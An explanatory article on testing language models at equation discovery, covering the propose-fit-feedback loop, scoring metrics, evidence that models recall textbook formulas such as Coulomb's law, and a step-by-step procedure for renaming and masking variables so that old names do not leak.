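# Renaming variables to limit recall of known physics when language models are tested on equation discovery

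## Equation discovery with language models, and where variable names enter

Equation discovery, or symbolic regression, is the task of finding a formula that explains a set of measurements. Each row of the data holds the values of some input quantities and one output, and the formula computes the output from the inputs. Johannes Kepler did this by hand. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) recounts that he gained access to the best planetary tables of his time in 1601 and arrived at an ellipse after four years and about forty failed attempts on the Mars data. An early computer program, BACON, rediscovered forms of well-known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences of measured quantities that stay constant. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, places today's systems in the same tradition.

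In the last few years, researchers have used large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the search. These models bring scientific knowledge to the task, which makes them useful but also hard to test. Many of the standard test formulas are textbook physics, and a model trained on the textbooks may recall a formula, meaning it produces the formula because it appeared in training, without inferring it from the data. A common safeguard is renaming, in which the tester replaces meaningful names such as "mass" or "charge" with generic symbols such as x1 and x2 and changes nothing else. The effect of renaming depends on where the names enter the process.

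### The Feynman benchmark and Coulomb's law

The best-known test set comes from *AI Feynman*. Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university course, and added 20 harder ones from other textbooks on mechanics, electrodynamics, gravitation and quantum field theory. For each equation they generated 100,000 rows of data, drawing the inputs at random (mostly between 1 and 5) and computing the output from the formula. They built the set to test their own solver, which found all 100 Feynman equations, while the best earlier software had found 71.

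Problem I.12.2 in this set is Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges:

F = q₁q₂ / (4π ε r²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them, and ε is the permittivity, a property of the surrounding medium that weakens the force. After renaming, the law reads x0·x1 / (4π·x2·x3²). A few rows, tidier than the random ones in the benchmark, show how someone could work it out from numbers alone:

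| x0 (q₁) | x1 (q₂) | x2 (ε) | x3 (r) | output (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.030 |

Doubling x0 doubles the output, and doubling x2 halves it. Doubling x3 divides it by four, which suggests an inverse square. Seeing these patterns doesn't require knowing that x3 is a distance. The numbers also don't look like laboratory data, because the permittivity of empty space is about 8.9 × 10⁻¹² in standard units, far outside the range from 1 to 5.

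The benchmark was built for programs that work on numbers. Each entry contains a data table, a table of physical units and the equation for checking answers, but no description of the problem in words. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-SRBench* that language-model methods need such descriptions, so whoever tests a language model on these problems has to write them. The words that make recall easy come from these added descriptions.

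### How older methods search

Genetic programming treats a formula as a tree, with operations such as × and ÷ at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. It starts with a population of random trees, measures how well each fits the table, and keeps the better ones. It then alters these at random or swaps branches between them, and repeats the whole process over many generations. PySR is a widely used program of this kind.

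Sparse regression starts from a fixed list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x. It looks for a weighted sum of them that fits the data while most of the weights are zero. It is fast, but it can only find a formula that is a sum of terms on the list. Coulomb's law is a single product, so a list of simple powers would miss it. Taking logarithms gets round that:

log F = log x0 + log x1 − log x2 − 2 log x3 − log 4π

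This is a plain linear equation, and on noise-free data ordinary least squares returns the exponents 1, 1, −1 and −2 at once.

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, describe a further family: small neural networks that train only on number tables and the formulas behind them, with no ordinary text. In all these methods a column label has no influence on the search. Change "charge" to "x0" and the program returns the same formula in other letters. (Units are a different matter. *AI Feynman*'s solver could use the unit table to simplify a problem before searching. It also solved Coulomb's law without that step, and with the step it needed only ten rows of data.)

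Coulomb's law is an easy problem even for a program with no knowledge of physics. It is a useful example because a language model that returns it could quite possibly have found it in the data.

### The loop: propose, fit, feed back

The usual way to put a language model to work on the task follows Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*. Their system presents the problem as an unfinished piece of Python code. For Coulomb's law, a prompt in that format would look roughly like this:

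```
# Find the formula for the electric force between two charges.

def equation_v0(q1, q2, epsilon, r, params):
    """
    q1: charge of the first particle
    q2: charge of the second particle
    epsilon: permittivity of the medium
    r: distance between the particles
    params: constants to be fitted
    Returns: force
    """
    return (params[0]*q1 + params[1]*q2
            + params[2]*epsilon + params[3]*r + params[4])

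def equation_v1(q1, q2, epsilon, r, params):
    # improve on equation_v0
```

The loop then runs as follows.

1. The model completes the last function. It supplies only the shape of the formula and leaves the numerical constants open, for example params[0]\*q1\*q2/(epsilon\*r\*\*2). LLM-SR draws four such proposals per prompt.
2. A standard numerical optimiser adjusts the open constants until the formula fits the table as closely as it can. For the proposal above it would settle on 0.0796, which is 1/(4π).
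3. The system computes the remaining error and stores the formula if it improves on the best one so far in its group. (LLM-SR keeps ten separate groups, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else.)
4. The system draws two stored formulas, favouring those with low error and short code, puts them into the next prompt as examples to improve on, and goes back to the first step. The original experiments ran for about 2,500 rounds.

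The prompt contains the variable names in the problem statement, the function's arguments and each argument's description. After the first round, it also contains them in the earlier formulas included as examples. The optimiser works on columns of numbers, and the error is the same whatever the columns are called, so the names can affect only what the model proposes.

The measurements never appear in an LLM-SR prompt. They affect the model's output indirectly, by determining which earlier formulas it is given to build on. Other systems put data in the prompt. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression*, Merler, Haitsiukevich and colleagues (2024) included up to 40 data points and the five best formulas so far with their errors, but no names or context. *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that sends the data with or without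 scientific context. A refinement prompt in *DIGEST* (2026) contains data points, earlier functions with their errors, and an instruction to write the letter c wherever a constant belongs.

The newest tests give the model more control over proposing, fitting and checking formulas. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents with up to 30 turns each. The agents write their own Python code to analyse the data, fit constants and compare candidates, then submit a formula. They choose when to do each step and how closely to examine the data.

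### Scoring a formula

There are two things to score: how well the formula predicts, and whether it is the right formula.

The usual measure of prediction is the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE:

NMSE = Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the formula's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect fit gives 0, and a "formula" that always predicts the average gives 1.

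Take Coulomb's law with the charges and the permittivity fixed so that q₁q₂/(4πε) = 1. The force is then simply 1/r². Suppose a search returns this instead:

F = 4.24·exp(−1.5r) + 0.054

| r | true force, 1/r² | wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 10 (outside the data) | 0.010 | 0.054 |

Over the five distances from 1 to 5, the squared errors add up to 0.0006 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 0.652. The NMSE is therefore about 0.0009, and the two curves nearly coincide on a graph. But the wrong formula predicts a force that levels off above zero as the charges move apart. At distance 10, the predicted force is more than five times the correct value.

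(Published NMSE values are not always comparable. Merler and colleagues divide by the sum of the squared true values, without subtracting the average, and on that definition the same formula scores 0.0006.)

To catch such cases, testers also compare the formula itself with the true one. The stricter measure is exact recovery. Under Udrescu and Tegmark's rule, a formula counts as correct if subtracting the true one from it and simplifying leaves zero, so the terms can be in any order but every constant has to be right. Symbolic accuracy, a more lenient measure, is the share of problems on which the proposed formula has the same mathematical form as the true one, whatever the values of the fitted constants. Coulomb's law with 0.08 in place of 1/(4π) would count as correct under symbolic accuracy but not under exact recovery.

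Because one formula can be written in many equivalent ways, a language model often judges whether a proposed formula matches the correct one. In the *LLM-SRBench* tests, GPT-4o compared formulas after their constants were removed, and it agreed with human judges on 123 of 130 sampled problems. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asking their judge model about each formula ten times and accepting it only if every answer was yes.

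Equations that fit the data well but have the wrong form are common in practice. On one oscillator problem, the true equation contained the term −5x·exp(0.5x), but LLM-SR returned 5(1 − exp(x)) instead. The series expansions of both expressions around x = 0 start with −5x − 2.5x² and first differ at the cubic term. The data lay roughly between x = −2 and x = 2, where the difference hardly showed. At x = 5, the second expression is more than twice as large in magnitude as the first. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) call equations "observationally indistinguishable" when they differ in structure but the available data cannot separate them.

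The two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders. On the rearranged physics equations of *LLM-SRBench*, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, LaSR had a lower NMSE than LLM-SR (0.0011 against 0.0091) but found the right form on only 6% of the problems, against 32% for LLM-SR. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same task and found that the better-fitting formula also met more of the source papers' scientific requirements 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Symbolic accuracy or exact recovery is therefore the better measure of whether a model has found a law, and a low NMSE is weak evidence of it.

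### What a correct answer measures

Suppose a model receives the prompt above, with "charge", "permittivity" and "distance" spelled out, and returns Coulomb's law. The optimiser fits the constant, the NMSE drops to zero, and the formula passes every test of form. These results don't show whether the model inferred the law from the data or recalled it after recognising the variable names.

The model may have worked out the exponents from the errors of earlier attempts, as a reader can from the four rows of the first table. It may equally have matched the description to a formula from its training data. Yao and colleagues conclude that final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Huang and colleagues make the same point about formulas that agents reproduce from memory.

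In a loop like LLM-SR's, the first prompt contains no measurements or fit results, so if the model proposes the right form in the first round, that form did not come from the data. In later rounds, or when the prompt includes data rows, the model could have recalled the form or inferred it from the data.

A language model can also use domain knowledge without recalling the formula. A physicist who had forgotten Coulomb's law would still expect the force to grow with each charge, depend on both charges in the same way, and weaken with distance, and would reject any formula whose units were not those of force. Such knowledge narrows the search a great deal without supplying the formula, and it is the main reason to use a language model for equation discovery. But the words that prompt the model to use this knowledge also make recall possible. Renaming the variables removes those words and leaves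 the table, the optimiser and the scoring unchanged, so a model that then fails may be missing the memorised formula, the physicist's expectations, or both.

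## Evidence that models recall textbook formulas

Renaming variables is worthwhile only if models recall textbook formulas when they see the original names. Testers can't observe recall directly, but they can check whether a model had the formula before the data could have led it there. The three main methods are measuring how predictable the true formula is to the model (its perplexity), tracking how quickly the error falls during a search, and asking for the formula without supplying any data (data-blind prompting).

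In an appendix to *LLM-SR*, Shojaee and colleagues used perplexity and error curves to check whether models recall formulas. The models they used, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but researchers who built later benchmarks adopted their conclusion that the Feynman problems are a poor test for language models.

### How predictable the formula is

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can therefore feed it a finished text and look up how probable it found each token. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

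PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A model that assigns a probability of 1 to every token in the text has a perplexity of 1. If it splits the probability equally between two tokens at every step, and the actual token is always one of them, the perplexity is 2.

Take Coulomb's law written as `q1*q2/(epsilon*r**2)`, which has 11 tokens if every symbol counts as one. Suppose the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is then 1.11. Now replace the exponent 2 with 1.5, and suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.001 and the others 0.9 as before. The perplexity rises to 2.06, so a single unexpected symbol nearly doubles it. (The probabilities are made up.)

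Shojaee and colleagues gave Mixtral a description of each problem followed by its true equation, and computed the equation's perplexity. They compared the median for the Feynman problems with the perplexity of three equations they had written themselves, two for oscillators and one for the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. (They could not do this for their fourth new problem, on the stretching of aluminium, because it uses laboratory data with no known true formula.) The Feynman median was significantly lower, which they interpret in the appendix as a sign that Mixtral had probably memorised those equations.

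Recall would produce that result, but so would ordinary familiarity with how formulas look. In the new growth equation, temperature enters through this factor:

tanh(k(T − x₀)) / (1 + c(T − x_decay)⁴)

Shojaee and colleagues chose the bacterial growth equation because its structure is uncommon in the literature on bacterial growth. Even a model not trained on Coulomb's law would still predict a product divided by a squared distance more easily than this equation. Three equations are also a small comparison group.

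High perplexity can also mislead, because a model may assign low probability to a formula it can recall well if the notation is unusual, for instance with `r**-2` written first. Measuring perplexity requires the model's probability for each token of a text that the model did not generate. Open-weight models such as Mixtral provide these probabilities, but most commercial services do not.

### How fast the error falls

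A second kind of evidence is how the error falls during the search. If a model recalls the formula, it should write it at the start and the error should drop to almost zero at once, whereas a model working by trial and error should improve in steps, as each round of feedback rules something out or adds a term. On one of the new oscillator problems, LLM-SR found the sinusoidal driving term early and the more complicated terms later, so the error fell in stages.

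With GPT-3.5, LLM-SR reached a low NMSE on Feynman problems in fewer than 20 iterations, and often in a single pass, out of a full run of about 2,500. The new problems took longer. The appendix also prints some of the first answers. One prompt asked for the intensity of light where two coherent beams interfere, given the two intensities I1 and I2 and the phase difference delta. The true formula is

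I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ

and the model immediately wrote

`params[0]*np.sqrt(I1*I2)*np.cos(delta) + params[1]*I1 + params[2]*I2 + params[3]`

Apart from an extra constant at the end, this is the textbook expression with unspecified coefficients. For refraction, where the true formula is θ₁ = arcsin(n sin θ₂), the model wrote an arcsine of n times a sine, again with extra constants. An earlier version of the appendix had the error curves but no perplexity test. In it, Shojaee and colleagues showed a third example and concluded more cautiously that the models "may have memorized or become overly familiar with" these equations.

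The printed answers are better evidence of recall than the curves. The model produced them before getting any feedback from the data, and the square root of I₁I₂ multiplied by a cosine is hard to guess by chance, so it must have come from the model's training. But a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens across the benchmark.

### Easy equations also fit fast

Another, simpler explanation for the curves is that many Feynman equations are easy. Suppose someone has never seen Coulomb's law but expects the force to grow with both charges in the same way and to weaken with permittivity and distance. If they try only products with exponents of 1 or 2, they have two choices each for the charges, the permittivity and the distance, which makes eight candidates. At LLM-SR's four proposals per round, they would find the law within two rounds if they didn't repeat a guess.

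It could also leave the exponents open:

`params[0]*(q1*q2)**params[1]*epsilon**params[2]*r**params[3]`

The optimiser can then fit all the numbers, so the error can drop to zero in the first round even if the model doesn't recall Coulomb's law.

Even a mediocre guesser does well within 20 iterations because it can make 80 proposals. If each one independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

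The new problems, by contrast, are hard for other solvers too. PySR, which uses no text, still had an NMSE of 0.038 on the bacterial growth problem after more than two million iterations, while Udrescu and Tegmark's solver found every Feynman equation. So the two sets of problems would give different error curves even if GPT-3.5 had memorised nothing. High scores on the Feynman benchmark are ambiguous for the same reason. *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the search, recovers 95% of the Feynman equations exactly, but that figure alone could reflect recall, good search or both.

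Shojaee and colleagues also report sharp drops in error on the new problems, and attribute these drops to scientific knowledge that steers the search towards promising forms. They may well be right, but then a sharp drop on a Feynman problem could have the same cause.

Abhyankar and colleagues saw the same rapid fall on Feynman problems with a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but the model recovered only about a quarter of the equations exactly.

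A fairer comparison matches the equations for complexity, for example by the number of variables and operations. If the error still falls faster on the textbook equations than on unfamiliar ones of the same complexity, complexity can't be the reason. Shojaee and colleagues later made such a comparison in *LLM-SRBench*, using rearranged physics equations. Matched equations can still differ greatly in how hard their constants are to fit. An unknown frequency inside a sine, for example, is much harder to fit than an unknown factor in front of a product. Textbook formulas also tend to have typical forms, which a model with domain knowledge is more likely to propose even when it has not memorised the particular equation.

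### Asking without the data

In data-blind prompting, the tester keeps the description of the variables, removes the measurements and asks the model for the formula. Search difficulty does not affect the result, because there is no search. If the model gives the correct formula, it cannot have derived it from the data.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on their fourteen models before giving them any data from the 118 research problems. For each problem, they gave each model only the specification of the input and output variables and had it write five Python versions of the formula. They counted a problem as recalled if at least three of the five had the same structure as the best published formula. GPT-4.1 judged the matches. On 135 sampled items, its agreement with a panel of five experts was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by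 chance).

The three-out-of-five rule screens out most lucky guesses. A model with a 20% chance of writing the right structure on each attempt would pass only about 6% of the time.

All fourteen models recalled the formula on 11 of the 118 problems, and no model recalled it on 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, with 52 formulas (44.1%). These formulas come from research papers, so they should be less familiar than textbook physics. In a matched comparison with ten models, recall was far higher on the Feynman equations, which is the most direct evidence that today's models still recall formulas from the Feynman benchmark.

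Once they had data, the agents beat the published formula more often on problems where recall was low. This may be because a model that recalls a formula settles for it, or because widely known formulas are better and so harder to improve on.

The weakness of data-blind prompting is that a model can get a formula right without having memorised it. Suppose the inputs are a pendulum's length in metres and the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, and the output is the period in seconds. The only product of powers of the inputs that gives seconds is √(length/gravity). A model that knows how units work could write this down without having seen the pendulum formula, and the optimiser would supply the missing factor of 2π.

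Dates can help separate memory from inference. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of whether models can generate research ideas, gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 papers and asked it to state each one's problem, method and findings. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average was 87.9 for papers dated November 2025 and 52.6 for those dated December. Titles don't become less informative from one month to the next, so the drop most likely marks the end of what the model saw in training. The December score is then a rough measure of how much it can infer from a title. A similar check would work for newly published formulas, but not for the Feynman equations, which are all older than any language model.

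A model that can recall a paper also does not necessarily use that memory on a task. The audit in *FrontierOR* (2026), a test of algorithm design based on published papers, again gave models only the titles. A judge flagged Claude Fable 5 on 103 papers, 57.2% of the total, for giving details it was unlikely to have guessed. No other model was flagged on more than 30. Yet leaving out the flagged tasks changed each of Claude Fable 5's three reported scores by only 0.03. *FrontierOR* therefore treats a flag as evidence that the model is familiar with the paper, but not as proof that it used its memory on the task. Nor does it treat the absence of a flag as proof that the model had no memory of the paper.

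*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated copies of real laboratories, found that two models scored little or no higher on tasks whose source study they could name. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the other 22. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0 on the 16 tasks whose source it named and 58.7 on the other 15, but it recalled the conclusion of only one of the 16 studies. Recognising a study is of little use to a model that doesn't remember the findings. Textbook laws are different, because a model that recognises Coulomb's law from the variables almost certainly knows the formula.

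Some variants of the test give the model only part of the data. *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (2025) applies LLM-SR to simulated collisions in which an electron and a positron turn into a pair of muons. LLM-SR received data only for muons that flew off roughly at right angles to the beam. It still found the correct formula for all angles, whereas PySR, in several independent runs, settled on a convoluted fraction that fitted the narrow range but failed outside it. The language model evidently supplied information that was missing from the data, which could have been the remembered formula or just general knowledge of what such formulas look like.

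A tester can also check whether a model's answer depends on the data by giving it the wrong data. In *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026), a model had to identify the equation behind a physical field, such as a flow, from a summary of measurements. Its accuracy was 0.720 with the right summary but 0.244 with the summary from a different sample, which is below the roughly 0.39 that comes from always giving the same equation. Swapping the data would have made little difference if the model had been reciting a formula triggered by the problem description, so the model was following the measurements, even to a wrong answer.

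### Names as retrieval cues

Variable names are likely to act as retrieval cues, helping a language model recall a formula it has stored. The model learns which text tends to follow other text. In physics books and lecture notes, the words "charge", "permittivity", "distance" and "force" repeatedly appear next to the same formula, often with the same symbols q, ε and r, so a prompt containing those words makes that formula a likely continuation. If the variables are named x0, x1, x2 and x3 instead, the prompt could belong to any function of four inputs, and no particular formula stands out.

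Yao and colleagues write that a model can recall a formula directly from cues such as variable names and problem descriptions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) add units in *A-SR*. Both papers give this as a reason for caution, but neither observation is an experimental test of the effect of names.

An answer that is wrong for the given problem but would be right for a familiar version of it is hard to explain without recall. Current models give such answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on predictions in invented worlds whose physical rules were stated in the prompt. In the hardest of these worlds, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 gave a ratio that follows only from a relation in ordinary physics, not from the stated rule.

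Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used the same idea to study names, in computer code. They gave models a program and an input and asked for the output. A program computes the same result whatever its variables and functions are called, so the names should not matter. The test programs were 96 solutions to competitive programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 37 more descriptive programs from another, ClassEval, all chosen for their complicated control flow. Le and colleagues renamed everything in four ways:

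- neutral placeholders such as var1 and method1
- look-alike strings of characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as the names of hormones
- misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers up

The share of correct outputs on LiveCodeBench, in percent and averaged over five runs, was as follows.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
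|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every model's accuracy, but lost recall can't be the whole explanation. Misleading names remove the original names as completely as look-alike names do, yet they barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Look-alike names probably lower accuracy more because the model mixes up the variables, as a human reader would.

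The more telling experiment measured recall separately. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new program inputs that changed the correct output, and dropped programs with so few possible outputs that a match could easily be a coincidence. They then counted how often a model still gave the output for the original input in the public benchmark. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names, and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench, and on ClassEval the effect was close to zero.

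Calculation would hardly ever produce an old output for a new input, so these models had memorised some of the answers. The programs behaved identically under every set of names, so the fall in the counts suggests that the names helped trigger the memory. Under misleading names, GPT-4o gave far fewer old outputs, but its accuracy on the original inputs barely changed. This suggests that it could calculate most of the answers and did not depend on remembering them.

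However, the counts are small and concern code. Le and colleagues report them only for look-alike and misleading names, not for neutral placeholders, the equivalent of x1 and x2 in equation discovery.

Renaming should remove a larger share of the cues in equation discovery than it does in code, provided that the tester also deals with the descriptions. In the code experiment, the model still received the whole program after the renaming, and the program's structure may have triggered the old outputs that remained. In an equation-discovery prompt like LLM-SR's, the names and descriptions are almost the only information about the law that the model gets before the search begins.

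## How the renaming is done

A prompt can reveal a law through its variable descriptions and problem context as well as its variable names. If a tester changes `q1` to `x0` but leaves the line "x0: charge of the first particle", the description still reveals that x0 is a charge. Renaming alone therefore does little when the prompt also describes the variables. Testers usually need masking, which removes the names along with the descriptions, the problem context, or both.

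### The layers of a prompt

Wang and colleagues print a full prompt they used to get a formula from a language model in a single reply. It describes the output and each input, lists 30 rows of data and asks for a formula with open constants. The prompt below adapts that format to Coulomb's law, with four rows instead of 30. It adds a title, a line of context, units and an earlier attempt, all of which other prompts may include.

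```
Problem: Feynman I.12.2, Coulomb's law
Two charged particles sit at rest in a uniform medium.

Find a formula for F, the electric force between them (newtons), from:
  q1: charge of the first particle (coulombs)
  q2: charge of the second particle (coulombs)
  epsilon: permittivity of the medium (farads per metre)
  r: distance between the particles (metres)

Data (q1, q2, epsilon, r, F):
  2, 3, 1, 2, 0.119
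  4, 3, 1, 2, 0.239
  2, 3, 2, 2, 0.060
  2, 3, 1, 4, 0.030

Best attempt so far: F = c0*q1*q2/(epsilon*r), NMSE 0.033

The formula should make physical sense. Use only q1, q2, epsilon and r,
and write unknown constants as c0, c1, ...
Give only the right-hand side of the formula for F.
```

The name `q1` occurs in the list of variables, above the data, in the earlier attempt and in the rule about which names to use. If the tester overlooks any of these, the model can work out what `x0` stands for.

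A tester can strip this prompt down layer by layer. The title has to go first, because it names the law. ("Feynman I.12.2" alone would be enough for a model that knows the benchmark.) Next comes the context, which here means the second line, the words "between them" and the request for a formula that makes physical sense. The task then reads:

```
Find a formula for F, the electric force (newtons), from:
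  q1: charge of the first particle (coulombs)
  q2: charge of the second particle (coulombs)
  epsilon: permittivity of the medium (farads per metre)
  r: distance between the particles (metres)
```

Units identify a quantity almost as well as a description does, since anything measured in coulombs is a charge. But they also let the model rule out formulas that can't be a force. A tester could try to keep that check without giving away the quantities, by writing units as powers of the base units. But permittivity then becomes A²·s⁴·kg⁻¹·m⁻³, which is about as distinctive as its name. Without units, the task is:

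```
Find a formula for F, the electric force, from:
  q1: charge of the first particle
  q2: charge of the second particle
  epsilon: permittivity of the medium
  r: distance between the particles
```

Removing the descriptions leaves one line:

```
Find a formula for F from q1, q2, epsilon and r.
```

This is still an easy prompt for recall, because physics books write Coulomb's law in the same letters. Only when the tester also replaces the names does the prompt stop pointing to electricity:

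```
Find a formula for y from x0, x1, x2 and x3.

Data (x0, x1, x2, x3, y):
  2, 3, 1, 2, 0.119
  4, 3, 1, 2, 0.239
  2, 3, 2, 2, 0.060
  2, 3, 1, 4, 0.030

Best attempt so far: y = c0*x0*x1/(x2*x3), NMSE 0.033

Use only x0, x1, x2 and x3, and write unknown constants as c0, c1, ...
Give only the right-hand side of the formula for y.
```

Hiding only the output's name is not enough, because input names such as "charge", "permittivity" and "distance" can let a model infer that the output is a force. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a few rows of a table and asked them to predict the output for a new row. This is numerical prediction, not equation discovery, but the prompts have the same layers. The score was R², which is one minus the NMSE, so higher is better. With five example rows, adding the input names raised the median R² by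 0.334. Adding only the output's name raised it by 0.063, and adding the output's name when the input names were already present raised it by 0.009.

Prompts that contain code have more places to check. Besides the task description and the earlier formulas, an *LLM-SR* prompt includes constraints on the variables and evaluation criteria, as *DrSR* (2025) notes, and the old names can turn up there too. The instruction in *LLM-SRBench* asks the model to complete a function while "considering the physical meaning and relationships of inputs". In a masked prompt there is no physical meaning left to consider, and the phrase only hints that the data come from physics. The function itself is easy to mask:

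```
def equation_v0(x0, x1, x2, x3, params):
    """
    x0, x1, x2, x3: inputs
    params: constants to be fitted
    Returns: y
    """
```

The scoring code that Shojaee and colleagues use passes the columns to this function by position, so it works whatever the arguments are called.

Masking can also matter when the model writes no formulas. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) uses a language model to steer a PySR search and gives the model the variables' meanings and units. A model that recalls the law could steer the search towards it.

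### The procedure

1. **Build the map.** Give every variable, including the output, its own symbol: q1 → x0, q2 → x1, epsilon → x2, r → x3, F → y. The map has to be one-to-one, because otherwise nobody can translate the answer back. The symbols also must not clash with others in the prompt, such as c0 for a constant.
2. **Apply it to everything the model can see.** This covers the task text, column headers, function arguments, comments, example formulas and file names. Replace whole names only, because changing every letter r would turn `sqrt` into `sqx3t`. Remove the title, context, units and descriptions if the test calls for masking. Leave the numbers alone.
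3. **Run the test.** All feedback has to use the new symbols.
4. **Map the answer back.** For example, `c0*x0*x1/(x2*x3**2)` becomes `c0*q1*q2/(epsilon*r**2)`.
5. **Score it** against the true formula.

Yao and colleagues followed this procedure on 129 synthetic problems. In one condition, the model received the original variable names, a description of the field, the range of each variable and some numerical features of the data. In the masked condition, it received the same ranges and features, but with symbols such as x_1 and x_2 instead of the names, and no description. In both conditions, the model proposed 14 building blocks for a formula, and a separate program combined and fitted them. After a masked run, the program translated the building blocks back into the original variables before combining them. Because masking removed both the names and the description, comparing the two conditions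 can't separate their effects.

The NMSE depends only on the numbers, so it doesn't require step 4. Comparing the form of two formulas does require it, unless the tester renames the true formula too. Abhyankar and colleagues convert every method's output to the same x0, x1 and so on before a judge model sees it. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) counts a law as correct even if its variable names differ from those in the true law. That rule is safe only if the judge knows the map. A judge that accepted any relabelling would also accept x0·x3/(x2·x1²), which has the same shape as Coulomb's law but describes a force that grows with distance.

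A simple way to catch mistakes is to run the true formula through the whole procedure. It should fit the masked data perfectly and come back unchanged.

### Where the old names leak

An agent that runs its own code can usually list the files in its folder, so a data file named `coulomb.csv` undoes the masking. An error message from a scoring program that still uses the original names can also undo it.

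The order of the variables can also reveal what they stand for, which is easier to overlook. In the masked prompt above, the inputs still follow the order of the textbook formula (two charges, then permittivity, then distance). A model that guesses that the law is Coulomb's can use this order to guess which quantity each masked name stands for. Alphabetical order (epsilon, q1, q2, r) has the same weakness if the model has learned that the benchmark sorts its columns that way. Drawing a random order for each problem and rearranging the data columns to match removes this clue.

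Ordering cues are hard to rule out after an experiment. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) tested models on causal discovery, the task of working out which variables influence which, and found that they inferred the direction of influence more accurately with real names than with anonymous or shuffled ones. But the study could not rule out that ordering cues or familiarity with the benchmarks explained part of the difference.

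Labels for derivatives also reveal information about the system. Abhyankar and colleagues replace system and variable names with generic labels and remove field-specific terms, but they write the outputs as ẋ0 and ẋ1, where the dot means a rate of change over time. In one prompt, they also state that the task concerns ordinary differential equations. These details show that the system evolves over time and how many variables it has, which narrows the textbook candidates considerably. Such labels may be acceptable in a method built for these equations, but they would weaken a test of recall.

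Feedback can leak the original variable names if step 4 comes too early. A program might translate each formula back into the original variables to store and score it. If it then copies the stored version into the next prompt, a line such as `F = c0*q1*q2/(epsilon*r)` reveals the names that the masking hid.

Searching the saved prompts for the original names will catch most of these mistakes, but not the ordering cues. To check for those, the tester can show the model a masked problem and ask which law or benchmark it comes from. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) ran an audit and found that several well-known test networks were still easy to identify under obfuscated names. For the best-known ones, the model supplied a map back to the original names. The obfuscated names in that study still carried about as much causal information as the originals, so generic symbols should hide the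 source better. How identifiable a network was correlated only weakly, and not statistically significantly, with how much the language model improved the results. A failed check therefore shows that the model can recognize the problem despite the masking, but not that it used this knowledge to solve it.

### Choosing the replacement names

| Replacement | Coulomb's law becomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
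| Indexed symbols | x0·x1 / (4π·x2·x3²) | the numbers may preserve the original order |
| Random strings | kvu·tqe / (4π·mzo·hwb²) | the model may miscopy them or mix them up |
| Names from another field | rent·wages / (4π·tax·savings²) | they suggest relations from that field |
| Shuffled names | r·q2 / (4π·ε·q1²) | they suggest a wrong version of the law |

Indexed symbols are the usual choice, and they have few disadvantages when their order is random. Random strings contain no numbering, but the model may confuse them with one another, as probably happened with the look-alike names in the code experiments by Le and colleagues.

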